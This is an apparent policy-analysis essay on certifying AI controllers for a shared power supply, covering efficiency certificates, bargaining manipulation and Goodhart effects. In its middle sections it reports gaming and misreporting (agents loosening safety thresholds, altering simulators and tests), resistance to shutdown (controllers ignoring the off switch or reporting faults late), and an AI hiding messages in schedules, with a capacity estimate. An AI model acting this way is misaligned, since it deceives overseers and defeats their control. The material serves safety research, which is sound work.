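Supporters of efficiency certificates can reply that developers no longer have to find the proofs by hand. Ammann notes that AI has advanced faster than ARIA expected when the programme began, and is planning tools for proofs several orders of magnitude larger than any so far. Many AI agents would search in parallel, and the system would recheck only what a change affected. If searching for either kind of proof comes to take little effort, the developer is spared the most effort on the kind that used to take more work.

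The reply is particularly strong for gap certificates, because even a poor guess can yield a valid result. Suppose an AI proposes a multiplier of 500 for the factory's risk instead of 789.5. Aggressive then scores 7.5, and the checker correctly establishes that no safe lottery gives both parties more than that. A multiplier of 1,000 lowers this limit to 6.8. Better search brings the limit closer to 6.63, but the AI cannot push it below the true maximum, whether by mistake or by trying to deceive the checker.

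Checking is fast only if the certificate is of manageable size. Chatterjee and colleagues' checker needs up to about 30 seconds for a million states. At the same rate, a system with 30 independent switches would take about nine hours, which is acceptable for a yearly decision, but one with 40 switches would take more than a year. Parallel checking would help, as would the learned certificates that Ammann describes, in which a neural network computes the numbers for all the states so that nobody has to list them. The checker must then confirm the inequalities for whole regions at a time. An efficiency certificate requires it to check every available action in each state, while a constraint proof requires it to check only the action that the policy takes.

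Better AI may also find new policies. If the permitted set is a list, each new policy needs a check. Suppose an AI designs one that gives each party 7 with a risk to the factory of 0.0005. With the multiplier from the table, it scores about 7.39, which exceeds the old ceiling of 6.63, so the developer needs a new certificate. Shared's constraint proofs need no revision. A certificate that covers every action in the model would already allow for the new policy, as long as the policy uses only those actions.

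AI can also help write the world model, but a correct and easily produced proof about Aggressive is of little use to the factory if nobody has good evidence of what Aggressive would do.

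## Whether requiring an optimum makes a policy more dangerous

A policy can have a correct efficiency certificate and still be bad. If the world model or the parties' stated values leave out something important, a rule that accepts only optimal policies may force the developer to deploy a policy that is worse than the moderate ones the rule excludes.

Any danger comes from requiring an efficiency certificate, since the certificate itself does not optimise anything. A developer who needs one cannot deploy a policy that deliberately leaves some measured benefit unused, which leaves only policies at the limit of what the safety specification allows. If the specification omits a harm that grows as the controller pursues measured benefit, that harm is greatest at this limit.

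### A harm missing from the model

Suppose the controller of the power supply has a single setting t, from 0 to 10, which determines how hard it runs the transformers. The measured benefit to each party is t. Running the transformers hard also wears them out, but neither the world model nor the specification includes wear. If wear costs each party t²/8, the true value of a setting is

t − t²/8

| Setting t | Measured benefit | Unmodelled harm | True value |
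|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.125 | 1.875 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 12.5 | −2.5 |

Raising t increases both parties' measured benefit, so only t = 10 is Pareto-optimal. It is also the worst setting, and both parties would do better with the controller switched off. A value floor of 3 allows the best setting, t = 4, but it also allows t = 10. A gap certificate may be hardly better than a certified optimum. With a permitted gap of 2, the developer has to choose a setting of at least 8, and none of those has a positive true value. The gap would have to be 6 to allow the best setting.

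This outcome depends on how the harm grows. If wear reduced the value by only t/8, the true value would be 7t/8 and the certified optimum would truly be best. The seriousness of the worry therefore depends on how often omitted harms outgrow the benefit.

### Theorems about incomplete objectives

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, show why such harms might be common. In their model, a human cares about several attributes of the world, but the robot's objective includes only some of them. Limited resources force trade-offs between the attributes. They prove that if the robot's optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the robot could reduce it and use the freed resources to increase an attribute in its objective.

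Their example is a system that recommends content. The designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four scores can add up to at most 100. The system's objective includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose these two start at 1 each and the other two at 7 each, for a total of 16. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the total first rises, reaching 20 when all four scores are 5. If no score can fall below 0, revenue and engagement end at about 7.1 each and the other two at 0. The total is then 14.1, less than at the start, although the objective has risen from 2 to 14.1.

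A further theorem gives conditions under which the human's loss has no limit. Changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and some unmentioned attribute must be able to fall very low.

The same logic applies to people left out of a bargain. Suppose the power supply also serves a row of houses whose residents are not party to the agreement. Whether a policy is Pareto optimal for the hospital and the factory then doesn't depend on how much it harms the residents. Unless a risk limit or a value floor protects the houses, an efficient controller has to cut their power for even the smallest gain to the factory.

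Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, conclude, more alarmingly, that a very capable agent can cause a catastrophe by pursuing an objective that scores outcomes instead of actions. In one of their examples, a coding agent maintains the software of an energy grid and is scored on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, which reduces the number of outages, and alters the simulator so that the code still passes. These changes put the grid at risk of a catastrophic blackout, which an agent acting at random is unlikely to be competent enough to cause.

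The designers could patch this loophole once they knew about it, but there may be too many others to list. Marklund and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much information about human preferences a safe objective must contain:

information ≥ D / p

Here p is the best average chance that a capable agent could deliberately bring about a particular outcome. D measures how far the safety threshold lies above the true reward obtained by optimising an unrelated objective. Suppose the true reward is at most 1, the threshold is 0.5, and optimising an unrelated objective yields a true reward of about 0.001. Then D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a trillion, the designers must convey at least 4 trillion bits, or about 500 gigabytes.

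The bound depends on strong assumptions. The agent must know its environment and maximise the objective exactly. The values of different outcomes must also be independent, so the agent cannot learn from one kind of blackout that similar ones are bad. An extension of the theorem allows groups of outcomes with equal value, but the groups must still be independent. Marklund and colleagues also acknowledge that most examples of reward hacking (exploiting loopholes in an objective) in earlier research were benign.

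Goldilocks' Law, proved under similar conditions, states that a limited amount of optimisation can beat the starting point even if the objective contains very little information. It supports keeping moderate policies available, but it gives designers no way to find the right amount of optimisation.

### How often optimisation backfires in experiments

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often more optimisation leads to worse results. They used small simulated environments, such as grids that an agent has to cross. For each environment, they drew two objectives at random and treated one as the true objective. They blended the two to create proxies at varying distances from the true objective, then optimised each proxy with increasing pressure and recorded the true reward.

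In 19.3% of the experiments, which produced 30,400 data points, fully optimising the proxy gave a lower true reward than stopping at some earlier stage. The drop is therefore neither inevitable nor rare, but these environments had no verified safety constraints and the proxies were random blends, so the percentage is a poor guide to how often a certified policy would show the same drop.

This has a geometric explanation, in which each policy is a point in a solid with many flat faces and each objective is a direction. Optimising a proxy moves the point in the proxy's direction until it reaches a face, and then along that face. If the angle between the proxy and the true objective is less than 90 degrees, the first stretch improves both. But each face forces a turn, after which the path may lead away from the true objective. This risk is higher at later turns, and the path ends at the certified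 optimum.

Karwowski and colleagues also found a rule for stopping optimisation safely. If the developer knows that the angle is at most θ, optimisation should stop once the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below a threshold that rises with the sine of θ. In the experiments this rule prevented every drop, but it reduced the reward by 10% to 44% on average, depending on the environment. If the true angle is larger than θ, the rule may give no protection.

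They also prove that the policy that does best in the worst case, over all objectives within the angle θ, is the optimum of a modified objective with a penalty for uncertainty. This weakens the case against optimality, because a developer could certify a moderate policy as optimal for a more cautious objective. In the transformer example, parties who suspected wear of t²/8 could subtract it from the measured benefit, and the certified optimum would be t = 4. But they would have to estimate a harm they had not modelled. If they guessed t²/16, the certified optimum would be t = 8, where the true value is 0.

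Marklund and colleagues cite 2026 reports by Zhong and colleagues of coding agents that modified unit tests, the small programs that check whether code works, to improve their benchmark scores. An agent can completely satisfy the goal of passing every test, which is the property Dalrymple and colleagues want in a specification, yet these agents still exploited the gap between passing the tests and writing code that works. A value floor would be equally vulnerable if a controller could reach it by tampering with the meter. The reports are therefore evidence that incomplete specifications are dangerous in general, not that requiring an optimum is especially dangerous.

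### Optimal policies and the off switch

Other research links optimal policies to seeking power, meaning the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) prove in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* that in many environments, most objectives make it optimal to keep options open and avoid shutdown.

The proof relies mostly on counting. In a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man, the player can die, eat a cherry or eat an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these endings. Death has the highest value in two of them, and the player has to survive to get the highest value in the other four. If there were 1,000 endings that required survival, death would be best in only one of every 1,001 assignments.

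The power supply shows how an efficiency requirement could turn this tendency into a rule. Suppose the operators switch the controller off 1% of the time, and each party receives 1 while it is off, as under Hold. If Shared obeys the switch, it yields each party 0.99 × 6 + 0.01 × 1 = 5.95. A version that ignores the switch yields 6, so the obedient version is not Pareto-optimal if both are permitted. The developer can prevent this by adding a constraint that the switch must always work. The certificate then has to establish Pareto-optimality only among policies that obey the switch. But an obedient controller could still score higher by giving the operators fewer reasons to use the switch, for instance by reporting faults late, so the constraints would have to cover that too.

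Turner and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem applies only to optimal policies in finite models where the agent sees the full state. They also acknowledge that it counts objectives as if all rearrangements were equally likely, whereas designers try to choose good objectives.

Giving up optimality would not remove the tendency. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) show that being retargetable is enough to produce it. A decision procedure is retargetable, roughly, if changing its settings can redirect it from one outcome to another. Even an agent that picks its final outcome at random will usually survive, because most outcomes require survival. Turner and Tadepalli expect more capable training methods to be more retargetable. A constraint that protects the off switch therefore does more good than allowing the policy to be suboptimal.

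### Designs that avoid maximising

A developer who wants a moderate policy can use a quantilizer, which chooses at random from the best few per cent of a trusted range of actions. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking from a large heap of apples that contains one rotten apple. If one in 1,000 trusted actions is disastrous, a random choice from the top tenth has at most a 1% chance of being disastrous. A maximiser would always choose the disastrous action if it scored highest.

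The protection depends on where the trusted range comes from. In the transformer example, if the range covers all settings from 0 to 10 equally, the top tenth lies between 9 and 10 and has an average true value of about −1.8. If the range comes from human operators who used settings between 2 and 5, the top tenth has a true value of about 1.9. The quantilizer then avoids the dangerous settings without any model of wear, because past operators never went near them.

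In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) replace the objective with an aspiration, a range of acceptable results. For example, an agent buying ten pieces of fruit could aim for any mix of apples and oranges that adds up to ten and costs at most one euro per item. It is not rewarded for finding the cheapest fruit. Jobst Heitzig, who helped design this approach, also belongs to the ARIA-funded team on aggregating safety preferences.

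Before each step, the algorithm calculates which average totals are still achievable. It then picks actions, partly at random, and sets a new aspiration for each possible next state so that the overall average stays within the original range. If the original aspiration is achievable, the agent is certain to fulfil it under the world model. Dima and colleagues present this as the kind of verifiable guarantee that guaranteed-safe AI requires. The aspiration can include minimum probabilities for good events and maximum probabilities for bad ones, so it can express both the parties' value floors and their risk limits.

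An aspiration, unlike a floor, can have an upper limit. With a range from 3 to 5 in the transformer example, any fixed setting the controller chose would have a true value of at least 1.875. But the algorithm controls only averages. A controller that chose t = 0 with probability 0.6 and t = 10 with probability 0.4 would have an average setting of 4, which is within the range, but an average true value of −1. Dima and colleagues therefore suggest preferring actions that keep the variation small. They also propose criteria such as staying close to a default policy and avoiding states from which a malfunction could cause great disorder. They advise against maximising these criteria, because any of them could have gaps of its own.

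The algorithm has so far needed a fully observed model with known probabilities in which no state ever recurs, although preliminary experiments with learning methods were promising. More generally, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that making agents optimise less strongly would reduce their performance too much to be worthwhile. It describes limiting how far ahead training looks as more promising, and cites work by Farquhar and colleagues (2025) in which this approach, combined with approval of individual steps, avoided multi-step reward hacking. Karwowski and colleagues likewise found smaller drops with short-sighted agents. A controller trained this way would often fail to qualify for an efficiency certificate covering a whole year, because it would miss plans that take months to produce benefits.

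### Whether verified constraints make optimisation harmless

Defenders of efficiency certificates can answer that the constraint proofs come first. If the specification included wear and limited its cost to 2, it would rule out settings above 4, and the certified optimum would be t = 4, which is also the setting with the highest true value. Even a rough limit that stopped the controller at 6 would leave a true value of 1.5.

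Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general version of this. If the robot keeps every attribute its objective omits at its starting level, and the objective values the other attributes as the human would at those levels, every gain in the objective is also a gain for the human. They warn that it is hard to make a robot avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes. But the constraints need not protect every attribute. If davidad's hypothesis is right that a short list of features covers the catastrophic harms, optimising within constraints on those features might still damage transformers or annoy residents, but it would not threaten anyone's survival.

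In the same model, it also helps if the human regularly replaces the objective with one that includes the attributes that currently matter most. If the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough, each step makes the human better off. The parties could approximate this by having the controller raise t gradually and inspecting the transformers before renewing the certificate. This would help little with harms that appear suddenly or that nobody can undo.

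Optimisation can still weaken a constraint proof by using up the safety margin. Shared leaves the factory a wide margin, but the lottery between Shared and Aggressive that maximises the Nash product leaves none, so it would break the limit if the true risks were 10% higher than modelled. The developer can restore the margin by overstating risks in the model, but has to plan this in advance, whereas a moderate policy leaves a margin even if nobody plans for one.

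The other half of the defence is that a policy without an efficiency certificate may have come from an equally aggressive search. Dalrymple and colleagues' framework does not restrict how the developer produces the AI system. A company could train its controller to maximise measured benefit, end up at t = 10, and deploy it with only constraint proofs. Commercial pressure would often encourage this. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that Goodhart's law applies to measures of harm too, so a specification for a strongly optimising system may have to be highly accurate. Dropping the certificate requirement allows moderation, but to ensure it the parties would have to demand something like an aspiration with an upper end.

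### An experiment that could separate the two views

None of these studies compares certified and uncertified policies under the same verified constraints, but researchers could do so in simulation. They would build a detailed simulator of the power supply and give developers a simpler model that omitted some harms, such as wear. The developers would use the simpler model and the same risk limits to produce a controller certified as optimal, a controller from ordinary training and an aspiration-based controller. The researchers would then run all three in the detailed simulator and measure the omitted harms.

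If the certified policy did much more damage than the other two, that would be good evidence against requiring an optimum. If the ordinary controller did just as much damage, strong optimisation would be the problem, and dropping the requirement would not solve it. If all three did little damage, that would suggest the verified limits were already preventing the serious harms, at least those that resemble the omitted ones.

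A reassuring result with today's solvers might not carry over to stronger ones. *Embedded Agency* distinguishes four forms of Goodhart's law, which tend to appear one after another as optimisation gets stronger. In the last form, part of the system works against the people who rely on the measure. Tests with weaker optimisation are likely to miss this form, because the adversary either does not exist yet or has reason to wait until testing is over.

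## Misreported preferences, disputed fallbacks and the choice left open

The adversary may also be one of the parties. A bargaining solver needs a fallback point and each party's values as numbers, and much of this information comes from the parties themselves. A party can therefore seek a better deal by lying about its own situation, without attacking the solver or the checker. With constraint proofs alone, nobody asks the parties what they value, so they cannot gain from misstating it. They can still exaggerate how much safety they need, and somebody still has to choose among the policies that pass.

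### A false fallback with a valid certificate

With the true fallback point of (1, 1), the Nash rule selects Shared. Suppose the factory falsely claims that another supplier has offered it terms worth f. The Nash product is then 5 × (6 − f) for Shared and 1 × (8 − f) for Factory-first, so the rule selects Factory-first once f exceeds 5.5. At a claimed fallback of 5.8, the products are 1.0 and 2.2. The solver excludes Hold and Hospital-first because both would give the factory less than it claims it can get elsewhere. The factory receives 8 instead of 6, and the hospital 2 instead of 6. The developer can still supply a valid efficiency certificate for this result, because the checker takes both the reported fallback and the world model as given.

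The hospital can do the same. If both claim 5.8, Shared is the only policy that gives each at least that much, so the lies offset each other. If both claim 6.5, no permitted policy satisfies them and they stay on Hold, where each gets 1. The developer could then prove that no agreement is possible, and the proof would be correct for the reported figures.

An auditor might ask to see the other supplier's offer. The factory could respond by making its claim true, for instance by buying a generator to use if the talks failed. Nobody would have lied, but the money spent on the generator would be wasted if the talks succeeded.

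Defining the fallback as a policy, such as Hold, doesn't help much, because the factory still reports what Hold is worth to it and could report 5.8. It could also report its fallback truthfully and understate the alternatives. If it reported 2 for Shared and 1.5 for Hospital-first, instead of 6 and 2, Factory-first would again have the highest product. Measured quantities such as megawatt-hours would be harder to falsify, but they would not reflect that an hour of power matters more during an operation than at night.

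If the parties used zero-knowledge proofs to keep their reports private, the factory would have to guess how far it could exaggerate, although in this example any claim between 5.5 and 8 succeeds. But the hospital could no longer notice that the factory's claim was absurd.

### When everybody lies

Economists have studied what happens if all parties misreport as cleverly as they can. Kıbrıs gives an example in which the European Union and a candidate country negotiate a tariff t between 0 and 1, which the country wants high and the Union wants low. If the country values the tariff at t and the Union values it at 1 − t, the Nash rule sets it at 0.5. If the country's value is √t instead, the tariff falls to 0.33. A 10% higher tariff raises √t by only about 5%, so the product of the two values, which the Nash rule maximizes, peaks at a lower tariff. A party whose value function flattens in this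 way is averse to risk, and the Nash rule gives it a smaller share as a result.

The country therefore does better by hiding its risk aversion and reporting t, which brings the tariff back to 0.5. In the example, each side should report a straight line whatever the other reports. If both do, the tariff is 0.5 regardless of their real preferences.

*Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining* (Crawford and Varian, 1979) establishes a general version of this for cases where everyone knows how each party ranks the options, so the parties can misstate only the strength of their preferences. Under the Nash rule, each party then does best to appear as tolerant of risk as its ranking allows. If they are dividing a single good, they get equal shares. The outcome no longer reflects the differences that the Nash rule was supposed to take into account, but the whole good is still divided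 between them.

However, the rankings are often private. Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, studied two parties who divide several goods and can report any increasing value function with non-increasing returns. Suppose the hospital and the factory divide 10 units of daytime power and 10 units of night-time power, and get nothing if they disagree. The hospital values a daytime unit at 2 and a night-time unit at 1, and the factory has the opposite values. If both report honestly, the Nash rule gives the hospital all the daytime power and the factory all the night-time power, worth 20 to each. But if the factory pretends to have nearly the same tastes as the hospital, it gets all the night-time power and about a quarter of the daytime power, worth about 22.5 by its true values.

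Now suppose both claim that day and night are equally valuable to them. The Nash rule then gives each ten units, and a tie-break can still give the hospital the daytime power and the factory the night-time power. Neither can gain by changing only its own report, because the rule guarantees the other party at least ten units, half of the most it could get by its own report. Two buyers with equal budgets would reach the same split in a market. Sobel proved that, for a class of bargaining rules that includes Nash's, misreporting in this way can produce every such market outcome.

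The theorem leaves open whether the parties will reach that outcome. Kıbrıs (2002), in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining*, points out that manipulation can also produce outcomes that are not Pareto-optimal by the parties' true values, even though a certificate based on their reports would still be valid. One remedy in the paper is to restrict the parties to reporting straight-line values, since for two parties dividing private goods every equilibrium in such reports is a market outcome. This doesn't always work for a good that everyone shares, such as a stable grid. In one of the paper's examples, straight-line reports lead to a wasteful level of a shared good, although the example uses an odd bargaining rule that changes abruptly at a certain report.

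These results only weakly support certified bargaining. They assume everybody knows what each party would have without an agreement, so they do not cover the factory's imaginary supplier. They also concern goods the parties can divide in any proportion, whereas an AI policy may have thousands of consequences that cannot be separated.

### Rules that remove the reason to lie

Another bargaining rule might not reward lying, but the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem limits the alternatives. The theorem, presented in the Stanford textbook chapter *Aggregation*, applies to any rule that chooses one winner from three or more options, each of which can win. If participants may rank the options in any order, such a rule either lets one participant dictate the outcome or sometimes rewards a false ranking. Asking participants to rate the options with numbers instead of ranking them does not avoid this.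 The theorem doesn't show how often lying helps a participant or how much a liar needs to know about the others.

It also doesn't apply if only some rankings are plausible. Suppose the three Pareto-optimal policies lie on a line, with Hospital-first and Factory-first at the ends and Shared in the middle. Suppose also that each party likes a policy less the further that policy is from its favourite. The parties can then each vote for their favourite, add one fixed vote for Shared, and adopt the middle vote. The hospital votes for Hospital-first and the factory for Factory-first, so Shared wins. Neither can pull the result towards its own end by voting differently. The checker needs no values or fallback point. But whoever placed the fixed vote had already decided that Shared was the right compromise, and policies that differ in many respects rarely form a line.

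Payments can also make honesty worthwhile, but Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that if a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, no voluntary scheme without outside subsidies can ensure that they make every mutually beneficial trade. SIGecom Exchanges (2026), a newsletter on economics and computation, introduces a survey of work that avoids the theorem by studying a mechanism that learns over repeated trades. That approach might suit a power contract that the parties renew every month better than a one-time deal.

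A lottery is another exception. If a randomly chosen party picks the policy, no party gains by misreporting its favourite. For the hospital and the factory, this is the earlier coin toss between Hospital-first and Factory-first, worth 5 to each on average. *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them* proposes this "random dictator" as the fallback for Nash bargaining. With a fallback of (5, 5), Shared is the only permitted policy that benefits both parties. If the factory lied to get rid of Shared, it would end up with the coin toss, which is worse for it.

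The parties regain some room for manipulation if they can agree on other lotteries. The factory could claim that Factory-first is worth 9.8 to it instead of 8, which could replace Shared with a lottery that has an 11% chance of Factory-first. This would raise the factory's true average value from 6 to about 6.2, a far smaller gain than it could get by inventing a supplier.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue against aligning AI with everyone's combined preferences, partly because people would have an incentive to misreport their own. They propose that stakeholders instead agree on norms for each kind of AI system. Such norms resemble constraints more than a bargaining solution, although people could also agree on a norm for sharing benefits.

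### Parties who want others harmed

All of this assumes that the parties care about their own share. Pareto optimality does not protect the others from a party that wants them to suffer. When a party has a single favourite policy, that policy is Pareto-optimal however badly it treats everyone else, because any change would make that party worse off. Kıbrıs notes that a serial dictatorship, which satisfies one party as far as possible before considering the next, always yields a Pareto-optimal result. If the factory's owners also ran a rival clinic and wanted above all for the hospital's operating theatres to lose power, then without risk limits, a policy that cut off the hospital could have a valid certificate of Pareto optimality.

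Bargaining rules protect people better, because they never give anyone less than the fallback. But how well they protect people depends on the fallback, which was disputed in the comments on davidad's list. Cederborg objected that some people believe heretics deserve torment. If such a fanatic became the random dictator, a powerful AI could inflict that torment very effectively, so a few fanatics could lower the fallback for everybody they hate. Suppose one person in 1,000 is a fanatic, and a heretic's life is worth 10 under any other dictator but −1,000,000 under a fanatic. The heretic's average is then about −990. Even a miserable agreement counts as a gain over that, and the fanatics can demand a great deal in return for sparing people.

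davidad replied that the dictator would not be free to dictate everything. It could only choose among Pareto improvements over a world without superintelligence, and hurting heretics is not such an improvement because it makes them worse off than they would be in that world. This answers the original objection, since the heretic no longer has to buy protection.

Cederborg responded that there may then be no Pareto improvements. Two fanatics might have different definitions of heresy, under which everyone is a heretic to at least one of them. Anything that improved a person's life would then be unacceptable to one of the fanatics. If both would rather have no AI than one that leaves heretics unpunished, and no compensation could change their minds, these two people could block every proposal, even in a population of billions.

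How strong hostility must be to prevent a bargain depends on the options. Suppose the factory subtracts k times the hospital's value from its own. At k = 1, Shared is worth 0 to the factory, the same as Hold, while Factory-first is worth 6. The Nash rule therefore selects Factory-first, and the factory gains from its hostility. The factory prefers Hold to every other permitted policy only when k exceeds 7, and then no Pareto improvement remains. How many people have hostility that no benefit could outweigh is an empirical question, but even one of them could block an agreement under a rule that gives everyone a veto.

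The parties could try to keep the fanatics out of the bargain, but the outcome would still depend on who is left. In another of Cederborg's examples, the only two parties are Bob, who considers half of humanity heretics and wants them hurt, and Dave, who wants people to have good lives on average. The policies that both prefer to the status quo make non-heretics much better off and heretics much worse off. The heretics have no protection because they are not parties. Cederborg suggests giving each person influence over whether an AI adopts preferences about that person, but admits that the idea is very underspecified.

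*Aggregation* calls preferences about other people nosy, but its examples include wanting others to be treated fairly and not wanting strangers to see instructions for building bombs. Ignoring all such preferences would also mean ignoring a doctor's concern for patients.

The same chapter presents Amartya Sen's theorem that efficiency can conflict with individual rights when people have nosy preferences. In Sen's example, a prude would prefer that nobody read a certain book, but would rather read it than let a libertine do so. The libertine would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it than have nobody do so. If each controls only their own reading, the libertine reads the book. Yet both would prefer that the prude read it, so this outcome is not Pareto-optimal and has no efficiency certificate. A developer could obtain one by first making each person's right a constraint,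 which removes the forced reading from the permitted options. The constraints then protect people, and the certificate only confirms that no better option is available within those constraints.

Fanatics have less power when only the safety constraints have to be proved, because each party's constraint covers harm to that party and not its opinion of how others fare. But if fanatics could define harm to themselves to include other people's happiness, limiting that harm would restore their veto.

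### Safety demands as a bargaining tool

Self-interested parties can exploit risk limits too. Suppose the factory lowers its limit from 0.001 to 0.00015. Shared and Hospital-first expose it to risks of 0.0002 and 0.0006, so both now fail, and only Hold and Factory-first remain. An operator who wants a useful system has to pick Factory-first, which gives the factory 8. The factory gains as much as it would by inventing a supplier, without making a factual claim that anyone could check.

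The hospital cannot do the same, because every useful policy raises its risk to at least 0.0002, so a limit of 0.00015 would leave only Hold. It could instead choose 0.0003, which rules out Factory-first. If the factory keeps its limit of 0.00015, only Hold remains and both parties lose. If both choose 0.0003, Hold and Shared remain. A party can therefore use a stricter limit to block an unfair policy as well as to force one through.

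Efficiency certificates don't prevent this abuse, because Factory-first is then the Nash solution among the permitted policies. Every weakness in the constraints also affects a system that certifies a bargain on top of them.

The simplest remedy is a common limit that the parties cannot change by themselves. The sample specification in the 2024 Safeguarded AI thesis sets one threshold for everybody. A regulator could allow exceptions for parties that show a special need, such as a hospital with patients on ventilators. The risks a party already accepts are useful evidence of whether its demand is sincere. If the factory accepts a yearly risk of 0.001 from its own boilers, its demand for 0.00015 from the power controller is probably strategic. An inflated safety demand may waste benefits or shift them to someone else, but it doesn't expose anyone to more risk than they accepted. The same is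 true of a false report to a bargaining solver, provided the risk limits come first.

### Whoever picks among the policies that pass

With the original limits, four policies pass, and a hospital that operates the controller can pick Hospital-first. A neutral operator could sell the decision, since switching from Hospital-first to Factory-first is worth 6 to the factory. Neither case requires a false report, so an audit of the parties' reports would find nothing wrong.

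The operator may also leave the choice to an AI that nobody fully trusts, which could use it to send hidden messages as well as to favour someone. davidad's list considers an unsafe AI that hides messages in the plans it produces, and proposes limiting the complexity of those plans so that they cannot carry much information. If all of the controller's more than 16 million (2²⁴) possible daily schedules passed the safety checks, the AI could encode 24 bits in each day's schedule, or about a kilobyte a year. That is too little to smuggle out a copy of the AI, but enough for a password or a short instruction to an accomplice.

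Requiring the agreed bargaining solution would reduce this freedom, and might remove it if a single schedule has the best score, so an efficiency certificate could make a system safer in this respect. In practice, though, many schedules may tie, and a gap certificate by design allows any schedule whose score is close to the best. A fixed tie-breaking rule, such as taking the first schedule in alphabetical order, or a public lottery would help with exact ties.

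Public randomness can also replace the operator's choice. If a lottery picks one of the four passing policies with equal chances, each party gets 4.25 on average. The parties do worse than with Shared because the lottery often picks Hold or a lopsided policy. No one can influence the draw, but the operator can still manipulate the list. By submitting ten slightly different versions of Hospital-first, it would raise the chance of drawing one of them to 10 in 13. The hospital's average would rise to about 6.8 and the factory's would fall to about 2.7. Duplicates have no effect if the lottery draws a party instead of a policy, as the random dictator rule does.

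Voting takes the decision away from the operator but may hand it to whoever sets the agenda. Suppose the residents of the nearby houses join as a third party, and three policies pass every risk limit:

| Policy | Hospital | Factory | Residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| C | 4 | 0 | 8 |

The factory and the residents prefer B to A, the hospital and the residents prefer C to B, and the hospital and the factory prefer A to C. *Aggregation* calls such cycles the Condorcet paradox. If the parties vote on two policies and then put the winner against the third, the policy that enters last always wins, so the chair can choose the result by choosing the order. Whichever policy wins, one party gets nothing. A value floor of 1 would therefore rule out all three, and the developer would have to look for a better one.

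A certified bargaining rule moves the discretion to an earlier stage, when the parties agree on the rule, the weights and the fallback. They may argue just as hard then, particularly if they can already calculate which rule favours them. But they argue openly and everyone has to accept the terms, whereas an operator can make its choice without disclosing that it had one.

### Where errors in verified systems turned up

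Certificates shift attacks and honest mistakes to the specifications and assumptions, where Ammann observes that trust concentrates. Ammann wants tools that help stakeholders express their goals and that show auditors edge cases and hidden assumptions. Such tools should catch a hospital's failure to mention its ventilators, but they are less likely to catch a factory that deliberately misreports what it wants.

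An older study of verified software supports the concern about assumptions. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three systems whose code came with machine-checked proofs. They found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the layer that connects the verified code to the network and the disk, three were in the verification tools and two were in the specifications. They searched for more than eight months and found none in the verified protocols.

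Many of the bugs were mundane. One server assumed that one network read would always return a client's whole request, and crashed when it received only part of one. One specification failed to require that each request take effect exactly once. Two of the bugs in the tools could make them accept incorrect programs. The faulty components were typically only a few hundred lines long, which makes them practical to test, and the researchers built a toolkit that detects 13 of the 16 bugs. They caution that three research prototypes are a small sample. In 2026 the software-testing company Antithesis reached a similar conclusion about Raft, a protocol that one of the three systems implements. It concluded that running code is only as reliable as its programmers' assumptions and that formal specifications are rarely complete.

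Developers of guaranteed-safe AI should rely on few assumptions and test each one. An efficiency certificate adds assumptions, some of which come from people who profit if those assumptions are wrong. Fonseca and colleagues studied accidental errors, so their findings probably understate the problem for inputs that parties have a reason to falsify.

A capable AI could also influence the inputs by persuading the parties to want something else. One commenter on davidad's list considered this among the hardest catastrophes to specify formally. davidad proposes restricting the most capable AI to showing that a policy meets the specification, and drafting the specification beforehand with assistants no smarter than people. That precaution matters under every arrangement, but a persuasive assistant has more ways to influence a bargain, because a bargain depends on everything the parties value,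 not only on the harms they refuse to accept.

Each arrangement in the table is assumed to include constraint proofs, so all of them rely on the checker, the definition of harm and the risk limits.

| What the parties require | What else has to be right | Who divides the benefit | False claims that can pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint proofs only | The model's risks for the chosen policy | Whoever picks among the passing policies | Inflated safety needs |
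| Value floors as well | The model's risks and benefits for the chosen policy | Whoever picks, but only above the floors | Inflated safety needs and minimum needs |
| A certificate of Pareto optimality as well | Risks and benefits of all permitted policies, and the parties' reported values | Whoever picks among the Pareto-optimal policies | Inflated safety needs and distorted values |
| A certified bargaining solution as well | All of the above except the floors, plus the fallback point and the bargaining rule | The agreed rule, apart from ties | Inflated safety needs, distorted values and an inflated fallback |

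## Whether waste or unfair division drives parties away from safe systems

Each party may still be able to leave the safe system, whatever proofs the parties require. Suppose the operator of the power supply runs Hospital-first, which is worth 2 to the factory, and a vendor offers the factory an unverified controller worth 4. If the factory accepts, the new controller may overload the lines that the factory shares with the hospital. The hospital's proof about the certified controller is still valid, but that controller no longer runs the whole supply.

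The most direct argument that efficiency and fairness matter for safety is that a safe system protects nobody once the parties have abandoned it for an unsafe one. davidad's 2024 thesis makes the same point about applications, where a safe system has to be "an acceptable substitute for less safe alternatives". The argument's strength depends on how much waste and unfairness the parties will tolerate before they leave, and the thesis gives a simple model for calculating this.

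### ARIA's game of safe and mainstream AI

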